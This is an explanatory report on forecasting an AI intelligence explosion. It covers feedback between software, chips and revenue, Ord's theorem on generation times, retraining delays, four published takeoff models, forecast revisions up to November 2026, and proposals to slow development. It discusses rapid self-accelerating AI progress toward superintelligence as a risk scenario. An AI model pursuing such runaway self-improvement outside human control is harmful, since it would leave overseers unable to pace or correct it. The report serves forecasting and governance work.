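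An invented example with only software and chips shows how two technologies that would each slow down alone can speed up together. Suppose that doubling the quality of software makes software research 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast. Progress has to be twice as fast for the next doubling to take no longer than the last, so with software alone, each doubling takes longer. Suppose the same is true of chips. Now suppose that doubling either one also makes research on the other 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as fast. When both double, each improves 2^(0.8 + 0.3), or about 2.14, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 93% as long as the last.

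Two loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth alone can cause it together if the product of the links between them is larger than the product of their shortfalls. Here the product of the links is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the product of the shortfalls is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so growth is explosive. If either link were zero, it would not be. Chips clearly help software research by running more AI researchers and experiments, so it is also worth measuring the other link, which is how much AI speeds up chip research.

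The same economists apply the model to the whole economy in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research matters several times as much as automating one in producing ordinary goods, because chip research has had unusually high returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research, along with 5% of tasks elsewhere, makes output go to infinity within six years.

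The 13% figure is much less alarming than it looks. Davidson and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, so the tasks that only people can do never become a hard bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu tried to test a version of this assumption for labour and compute. With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and growth tails off. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. They show that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome them, but how fast AI will do that is an empirical question they can't answer with their model. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

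The economic loop could matter sooner inside a single company, where a better model brings in money for more chips. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5), and the loops' combined strength must exceed 1. If the money went only into compute for training, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the company's budget for new chips by about 6% to supply the missing 0.4. Spending on data and research compute would lower that requirement, but nobody has measured how much an extra point actually raises the budget. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors who expect future returns still fund most of the companies' spending.

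This loop is also slower than the software loop, because developers have to buy chips, build data centres and secure electricity before the money can improve the next model. Local opposition can delay it further. In the first three months of 2026, such opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects.

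## How long each round of improvement takes

Better software feeds back into AI research sooner than better chips do, but it still takes time. A lab has to find an improvement, test it, train a model that includes it and put that model to work before the model can help with the next improvement. The growth equation behind most forecasts omits this delay, so every improvement strengthens the research workforce immediately. Ord examines what happens when each round takes time, and calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

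A smooth growth curve ignores the time each round of improvement takes. This is often harmless. When a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, for example, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them, and a smooth curve describes the result well enough. But rounds of AI improvement can last months or years, and a smooth curve can then predict a kind of growth that the real process can't produce.

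### Growth with and without a final date

In the usual equation, AI improves at a speed proportional to A^p, where A is its capability. The exponent p equals 1 + λ − β, so it is above 1 whenever r is. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and A reaches infinity at a finite date (a finite-time singularity). Ord shows that growth can also stay faster than exponential forever without a singularity, a case this equation leaves out.

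| Kind of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Faster than exponential, no singularity: squares every year | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |
| Singularity: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | Infinite |

The curve that reaches infinity is the lowest of the three until its final year, so rapid growth so far is a poor guide to which kind of growth is under way. A forecaster can infer from a singularity only that the equation must stop working before that date.

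### Ord's theorem

Suppose the first round of improvement takes a time T₁ and raises capability by G₁, the second takes T₂ and adds G₂, and so on. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows without limit.

If the times taken by the rounds don't add up to a finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never exceed a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. But if the times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

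Even enormous gains don't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … of a year. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Each round multiplies A by 2^A, so A goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after 25 months it has 620 digits, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … to A. All the rounds together take about 101 years, so A does reach infinity, although it rises by only about 2 in the first two years.

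Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends mainly on how short the rounds of improvement can get. The examples also show that this is a bad measure of danger, since the process without a singularity would be far more alarming to live through.

### What happens when rounds can't get any shorter

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of a singularity, with the same arithmetic as the "speed explosion" that Chalmers later described. AIs doing research speed up the computers they run on, so the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months and so on, and all of them finish within four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double each time. The total time stays finite if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

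Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a chip.

| Doubling | Finished by, with no minimum | Finished by, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| 2nd | Month 36 | Month 36 |
| 3rd | Month 42 | Month 42 |
| 4th | Month 45 | Month 45 |
| 5th | Month 46.5 | Month 48 |
| 6th | Month 47.25 | Month 51 |
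| All later ones | Before month 48 | One every three months |

The two histories are identical for 45 months. At month 48, computer speed reaches infinity in one and 32 times its starting value in the other. From month 45 onwards, speed in the second history grows exponentially, doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year. This pace is eight times the original and stays constant.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI could shorten its rounds indefinitely, so he finds a similar course plausible for a real explosion. Progress would start exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI took over the work, the rounds would get shorter and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, but at a speed set by the machines. Finally the improvements would run out and capability would level off, possibly far below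 the limits of intelligence. For example, the best possible neural network might be much worse than the best possible AI, or there might be no data for learning some skills.

Growth returns to exponential only if each round improves AI by about the same proportion. If each round instead added the same fixed amount, growth would become linear. If the proportion kept rising, growth would keep accelerating, though without a singularity. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that the standard growth equation gives this last result if research labour depends on the software of three months earlier while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on today's. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, the total number of doublings then doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. Software that had doubled 20 times would have doubled about 40 times some six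 months later.

So a minimum generation time rules out a singularity in both cases, but it leads to steady exponential growth only if the gain per round stops growing. Ord doesn't show that it would stop. His phases are a reasonable guess about a process that runs into several limits. Li and colleagues' result assumes that r stays above 1 forever, which nobody expects.

### Why early growth rates can't settle it

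Ord imagines an important measure of intelligence growing by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and still finite after a century. Anyone relying on the usual equation would wrongly predict a singularity, because the growth is faster than exponential.

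Doubling times can mislead in the same way. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, then 0.75, then about 0.4, halving each time as in Solomonoff's example. But there can be no singularity, because each round still takes three months.

More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Whether there is a singularity depends on how the process behaves through every round, and later rounds can always differ from those already observed. Ord still counts accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants to know how far and how fast the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments could require the leading labs to report the generation time.

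Telling acceleration from steady growth is easier, but can still take too long if progress comes in large jumps. Li and colleagues model progress as separate discoveries that arrive at random and take effect immediately. Their observer knows the starting rate and what acceleration would look like, and must decide between the two with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. If each discovery improves software by 1%, the observer needs 130 discoveries and can expect to decide after 6.6 months, about 10 months before the singularity. If each discovery doubles the quality of software, the observer needs only nine, but these take about 17 months to arrive, and the singularity is then probably less than three months away. A real observer would know much less about the process, but might also have evidence from inside the labs.

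The choice of measure can create a singularity too. If an AI's reliability rises to 100%, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, even though the AI has not become infinitely capable. Ord gives the same warning about METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work that METR tests, but the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

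### How long real rounds take

The loops in AI research differ enormously in length.

| Improvement | Typical time for one round |
|---|---|
| An agent redesigns its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and instructions | Seconds |
| A lab trains a new leading model from scratch | About three months or more |
| A chipmaker builds a new factory | Years |
| Engineers replace today's most advanced method of printing chips | Decades |

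The speed of the shortest loop doesn't determine how fast the others run. An agent might rewrite its scaffold thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The fast loops can still add progress between one model and the next.

Training runs are the most important delay for a software-driven explosion, and they have been getting longer. In July 2025 Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected training runs to stop lengthening around 2027, at roughly nine months, because a lab planning a longer run would do better to start later with better algorithms and chips.

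That reasoning also suggests that runs would shorten during an explosion. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If ten years of such progress happened in one, the same calculation would give a limit of about one month. Labs could therefore make training much shorter without a technical breakthrough, though a shorter run on the same chips does less total computation.

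### Whether retraining would stop an explosion

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that having to train each new generation of AI from scratch would make a software-driven explosion accelerate more slowly but would not prevent it. Some people argue that the need for new training runs makes such an explosion impossible.

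Suppose that, ignoring retraining time, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace when retraining is included, a lab must also halve its training time. It can do this with one more doubling of training efficiency, if it uses the gain to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the lab needs two, so retraining matters most in the most explosive scenarios.

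Cutting a 100-day run to about three days would take five doublings of efficiency, or a 32-fold gain. Davidson and Houlden think a total improvement of at least a millionfold is possible, so this is a small part of it. It is harder to say whether a lab could complete a run in three days and then test and deploy the result just as fast.

Forethought also built a simple simulation of a sudden start, in which AI takes over all AI research while training runs are still long, and used it to measure how long software takes to reach infinity.

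| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 30 days | Retraining, first run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With training runs of about three months, Forethought considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely. The slowdown is much larger than 20%, partly because the labs in the simulation haven't shortened their runs in advance. Retraining also takes half of the computing power, all of which would otherwise go to research. Halving the research compute would roughly double the time by itself, which accounts for most of the slowdown in the 30-day column.

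These simulated explosions still reach infinity. This is consistent with Ord's theorem only because, in them, better algorithms keep speeding up retraining without limit. Ord expects training times to stop falling at some point, which would end the acceleration early.

Labs could also avoid full retraining by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, giving it better tools and prompts, or reducing the compute it needs so that more copies can run at once. These gains could make a very fast explosion possible even with long training runs, but Forethought's simulation leaves most of them out. According to Chan and colleagues, there is no direct evidence of how much slow steps such as training would hold back progress, and it is unclear how far the workarounds can go. Post-training can improve a model a great deal, but a lab that relied on it alone might eventually reach the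 limit of what the underlying model can learn.

### How the delay changes a forecast

The length of each improvement cycle affects the speed of an intelligence explosion more than whether the feedback is strong enough to produce one. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models delayed feedback using a ratio: the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, a small gain in AI's research ability leads to larger gains in later cycles. Cycle length doesn't appear in the ratio, but it limits how fast the gains can grow. If the ratio is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however fast the research is. With one-month cycles, the limit is about 130-fold.

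Burtsev's scenarios also show that a long cycle doesn't guarantee a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. He keeps the cycle at six months and varies only the strength of the feedback. The gap shrinks from about 53 years with the weakest feedback to less than six months with the strongest. It can be shorter than one cycle because improvements made before AGI are still taking effect. He chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, so they aren't evidence of how long the gap will be.

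If each round of improvement takes a long time, AI progress could keep accelerating itself but be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. Growth could still be dangerous without accelerating further. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, every year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

The most useful numbers for a forecaster are the length of the shortest achievable round and the largest gain possible from a single round. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, the last doubling of software takes about two weeks. If models still took three months to train, each run would have to deliver about six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, to keep that pace. If a run could deliver only three doublings, software would double at most once a month, and progress would be about 4.5 times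 as fast as today instead of more than ten times.

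## How complete forecasting models combine the arrival date with the other variables

To get a date from estimates of the returns to research, the supply of chips and the length of a training run, a forecaster has to combine them in a model where AI's abilities affect the speed of research, and the speed of research affects when new abilities arrive. Four published models try to do this. The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* assumes an arrival date and predicts only what follows, while the other three calculate the date.

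### Davidson's model: distance divided by speed

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models takeoff as a distance covered at some speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run, which depends on better software, cheaper computation and higher spending.

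Without any help from AI, Davidson expects the largest run to grow by an average of half an order of magnitude a year. Four orders of magnitude then take eight years. He refines this estimate in stages:

| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Distance divided by speed, no help from AI | 8 years |
| More detailed treatment of investment and bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also automates part of research and the economy | 5 years |
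| Median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs | 3 years |

Feedback from AI cuts the best guess from twelve years to five. The last step shortens it again, partly because the sampled requirement for AGI is low in some runs, which rules out a long distance.

Davidson's model also calculates when AGI arrives. It starts from a very uncertain guess at the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, then works out when the largest training run will use the equivalent of that much compute. The median arrival date is 2043. An earlier model by Cotra gave 2053 from the same training requirements, but it left out the speed-up from AI and assumed lower spending.

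Davidson's 2043 date now looks much too late, more because of his model's inputs than its structure. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

### *AI 2027*: a takeoff with a fixed start

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their April 2025 forecast to accompany a scenario in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so they assumed that date. They also assumed no growth in training compute. For each later milestone they estimated how long human researchers would take to reach it without AI, and how much AI would speed them up.

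| Step | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up at the start of the step | Median date at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5x | July 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25x | November 2027 |
| That researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x | April 2028 |

Four years of human work takes about ten months at a 5x speed-up and two months at 25x. The speed-up rises from 5x to 25x during the first step, and the simulated median is about four months. Altogether, the forecast fits 118 years of human work into 13 months. The inputs are extremely uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million. Their interval for the arrival of superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100.

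Fixing the start date simplified the forecast, but as a result it can't show whether a superhuman coder in 2032 would lead to a faster or slower takeoff than one in 2027. The team predicted the arrival date in a separate model.

### The AI Futures Model: three stages

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project combined the two halves into one model that uses the same formulas from the present day to superintelligence. Computing power keeps growing throughout.

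In the first stage, AI automates coding. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI can handle tasks long enough to replace a company's whole coding staff. It slows the trend as growth in chips and staff slows, and speeds it up as AI helps with research. It also bends the trend upward because AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and people are no longer needed. The third stage is the intelligence explosion, if there is one, which lasts until software approaches its limits.

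The fastest takeoffs usually happen when improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of AI's research speed-up quicker than the last. They are enough in 38% of the simulations, but with the median inputs each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. In the other 62% of simulations, more chips can still make a takeoff fairly fast.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland's own estimates were 30% and 60%. He thought the model left out AI's work on chips, factories and the wider economy, and a shift towards research that needs less computing power, both of which could speed up takeoff. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't trust the model very much for dates, and trusted it even less for takeoff speeds.

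### METR's model: eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, but changing just the one that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last can move its forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's Thomas Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine that parameter's value, so he built a model that doesn't use the time horizon, which he describes in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by METR in February 2026.

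His model uses two equations. One gives the speed at which software efficiency, S, improves:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when f is 0.9, ten times as much human labour goes into each as when f is 0. As in the growth equations above, a higher β means that ideas get harder to find faster. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and computing power help.

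The other equation gives the share of tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (C × S ÷ E)^(−v))

C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly the share of tasks AI can do rises with further increases in effective compute. That share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

In Kwa's model, the speed of research depends heavily on growth in computing power as well as on automation. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, automating 99% of tasks makes research only 2.5 times as fast (100^0.2, with α = 0.2), while one year of 2.6-fold growth in computing power makes it almost twice as fast (2.6^0.7, with ζ = 0.7). Kwa assumes that computing power grows at that rate until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that staff numbers double each year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year.

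The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032, a date that depends most on β and v. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow about 1,000-fold at the fast end of Kwa's range for v, and about 240-million-fold at the slow end. Kwa considers these inputs educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact year. He still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

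Kwa's conservative assumptions rule out runaway growth unless the inputs from outside the loop also grow that way. Even so, in most of his runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its current level by 2035, and software becomes at least a thousand times as efficient. As long as companies keep buying chips, someone who rejects every argument for a self-sustaining acceleration could still expect enormous change within a decade.

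### What each model includes

| Variable | Davidson (2023) | *AI 2027* takeoff forecast (2025) | AI Futures Model (2025) | METR's simpler model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | Calculated: AGI in 2043 | Assumed: superhuman coder in March 2027 | Calculated for each milestone | Calculated: 99% automation in 2032 |
| Research automation | Rises with effective compute | Set at each milestone | Coding, then research taste | A single share of tasks |
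| Growing difficulty of research | Yes, for software and chips | Inside the human-only times | Yes, for software | Yes, for software |
| Computing power | Grows with spending and better chips | Fixed | Grows on a set schedule | Grows on a set schedule |
| AI improves chips | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI's economic output pays for more research | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deliberate slowdown | No | No | No | No |
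| Covers the period after AGI | Briefly | Yes | Yes | No |

Newer models leave out some of what older ones include. Davidson's is the oldest and the only one in which AI helps to supply its own chips and money, though it covers little of what happens after AGI. None of the original versions explicitly simulated the time a lab needs to train a new model. Lifland and colleagues added this training time to the AI Futures Model in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

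### Whether an early arrival means a fast takeoff

In the models that calculate both when AGI arrives and how long it then takes to reach superintelligence, an early arrival usually goes with a fast takeoff. If that link holds, a forecaster can't estimate the two separately and add them.

Davidson gives two reasons. If AGI takes only a hundred times more effective compute than today's largest training run, the increase needed during takeoff can't be more than a hundredfold. Companies can also make that increase faster if takeoff starts early, because the largest run would still be using a small share of the world's chips. A developer using 1% of them could in principle scale up a hundredfold without anyone making another chip, whereas one already using half could only double.

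The AI Futures Project found the same pattern. Research taste improved at least as explosively as *AI 2027* assumed in 17% of all its simulations, and in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlation comes partly from an assumption the forecasters built into the model, that fast improvement in coding and fast improvement in taste tend to go together.

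Kokotajlo himself doubted it. He suspected that a late takeoff would be extremely fast, because many more chips would exist by then and the first methods to succeed would probably use them inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement. In Kwa's model, a company has nearly thirty times as much computing power at the start of 2035 as at the start of 2030. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* likewise argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.

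METR provides some separate support for this. In runs where automation comes around 2030, each human or AI coder has much less computing power than today, but in runs where it comes around 2035, each has about as much as today. If experiments are the bottleneck, the shortage would slow an early takeoff more than a later one.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because learning that AGI has arrived early is different from changing when it arrives. If a forecaster learns that AGI has arrived early, that suggests AI research was easier to automate than expected, so the next steps may be easier too. But if a recession or a law delayed AGI by three years, the technology would be no harder to build, and takeoff would start with more chips if companies kept building data centres in the meantime. So early arrival can be a sign of a fast takeoff even though delaying AGI wouldn't make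 takeoff slower.

Slower growth in chips and staff could affect both when AGI arrives and how long the takeoff lasts. If AGI needs a thousand times more computing power, growth of 2.6-fold a year provides it in about seven years, but growth of 1.25-fold a year takes 31. So if AGI doesn't arrive during the current boom, it will probably arrive much later. The slowdown could also lengthen the takeoff, because less computing power would be added during it, although the stock at the start would be larger.

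### Christiano's point about slow takeoffs

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that a slow takeoff gives society less time before AI has large effects, because AI that falls well short of superintelligence would already be changing the world. Suppose two people expect superintelligence in 2035. Under Christiano's definition, the one who expects a slow takeoff must also expect world output to double over four years first, which takes growth of about 19% a year. The other can expect an ordinary economy until 2034.

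Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's comparison holds the date of superintelligence fixed. People who expect a fast takeoff may also expect superintelligence in 2029, in which case the large effects come sooner on their view. Christiano's point is correct for any given date of superintelligence, but it doesn't show which side expects large effects sooner.

His definition also makes it hard for an early takeoff to count as slow. The world economy is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output soon doubled in a single year, the takeoff would count as fast. A comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, raises the probability of a fast takeoff in this sense from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability lies in cases close to the boundary between fast and slow.

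### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's first large revision made its forecast dates later, more because of corrections to the model than because of new evidence. With Lifland's inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* could put the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The forecasters hadn't noticed an implicit assumption in the older model that software progress doesn't get harder. Slower expected growth in chips and staff, the treatment of experiment compute as an input, and changes to other estimates each added about a year.

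New evidence then moved the dates back. The medians below are for an automated coder, which doesn't have to be as cheap and fast as the superhuman coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Estimates of AI's speed-up of coding, and AI companies' revenue, added as alternatives to time horizons |

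In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, both mainly because of data. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year instead of three. This was a judgement about what the data meant, and he made it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

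By August the forecasters preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding instead. Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up at 2x, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Lifland and colleagues derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would move the date up to about November 2027. The time-horizon and revenue methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging.

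In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. Preliminary data in July 2026 raised that to about 75%. The scenario, published in April 2025, has its takeoff during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from about the end of 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75% from about August 2027 to December 2028. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the takeoff in their 65% estimate became both later and longer, running from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

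The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%. AI's contribution to software research was also behind, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its level at the start of 2025.

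Of these variables, how much AI helps researchers matters most for an intelligence explosion, and it later surprised the forecasters. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the 1.7x speed-up implied by METR's assessment was five months ahead of the scenario, and even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given it less than a 4% chance. A model can predict benchmark scores fairly well and still be wrong about this speed-up, though one such miss doesn't show that the model is useless.

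### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland and colleagues responded with several new estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
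| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the five methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Several use METR's estimate and the others rely on figures from Anthropic, so an error about how fast that one company is progressing would affect most of the table. The February date is particularly fragile. It comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched an outcome the model had considered very unlikely, and it moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to match a 1.2x speed-up in May. The forecasters looked for what the model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

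The trend extensions are more persuasive because most of them give dates in 2027 or 2028 without including any further acceleration from AI. The forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a demanding version of AGI, would arrive before 2028.

Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and suggested that many people were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview (Patel, 2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. Superintelligence is a later and harder milestone, so his forecast isn't clearly more cautious than the AI Futures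 Project's.

### Asking people about the links directly

Forecasters can also state conditional probabilities without building a model. METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked 8people with experience of AI research or forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters" with outstanding records on general questions, whether AI progress would triple in speed. Progress would count as tripling if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

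The median answers were 20% from the experts and 8% from the superforecasters. When participants then assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Assuming that AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

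The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. They considered extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, but the superforecasters were split. The superforecasters also expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

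With 18 participants, the percentages mean little. The pattern is more useful, since it suggests that evidence about AI's research ability could bring people closer to agreement on acceleration without narrowing their disagreement about its consequences. The forecasts will also be tested soon. The last eligible two-year period starts in January 2027, so unless progress averages three times its old pace over an earlier period, it would have to do so from then on for the acceleration to count.

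### Slowing down on purpose

None of the four models includes a decision to slow down, and the 2026 forecasts assume that nobody makes one. Lifland and colleagues' August dates apply if companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and their November dates if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made that assumption less safe. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to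 90 days.

If research continues on smaller models during the six-week training delay, dangerous capabilities may arrive much less than six weeks later, because the postponed run can use whatever researchers discover in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project says Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, probably an international agreement.

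Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the effect of a waiting period that applies each time a company trains a new frontier model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model. It is still short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. On these figures, Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he had hoped pacing might add.

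*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. A pause before takeoff could make takeoff faster if it stops research but not the building of data centres. On Kwa's schedule, companies that paused for two years from the start of 2030 would have about four times as much computing power when they resumed. A limit on chips would prevent this buildup, so a forecast has to specify what people would slow down as well as for how long.

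A slowdown also depends on the other variables. Amodei cited rapid progress as a reason to slow down, so stronger evidence of an explosion could make people more likely to delay it. A competitor could instead respond to the same evidence by speeding up.

A forecaster can still roughly account for a possible slowdown. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 30% chance of a substantial slowdown, and that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. The milestone is more likely than not if companies go as fast as they can, but the possibility of a slowdown brings the overall chance below 50%.
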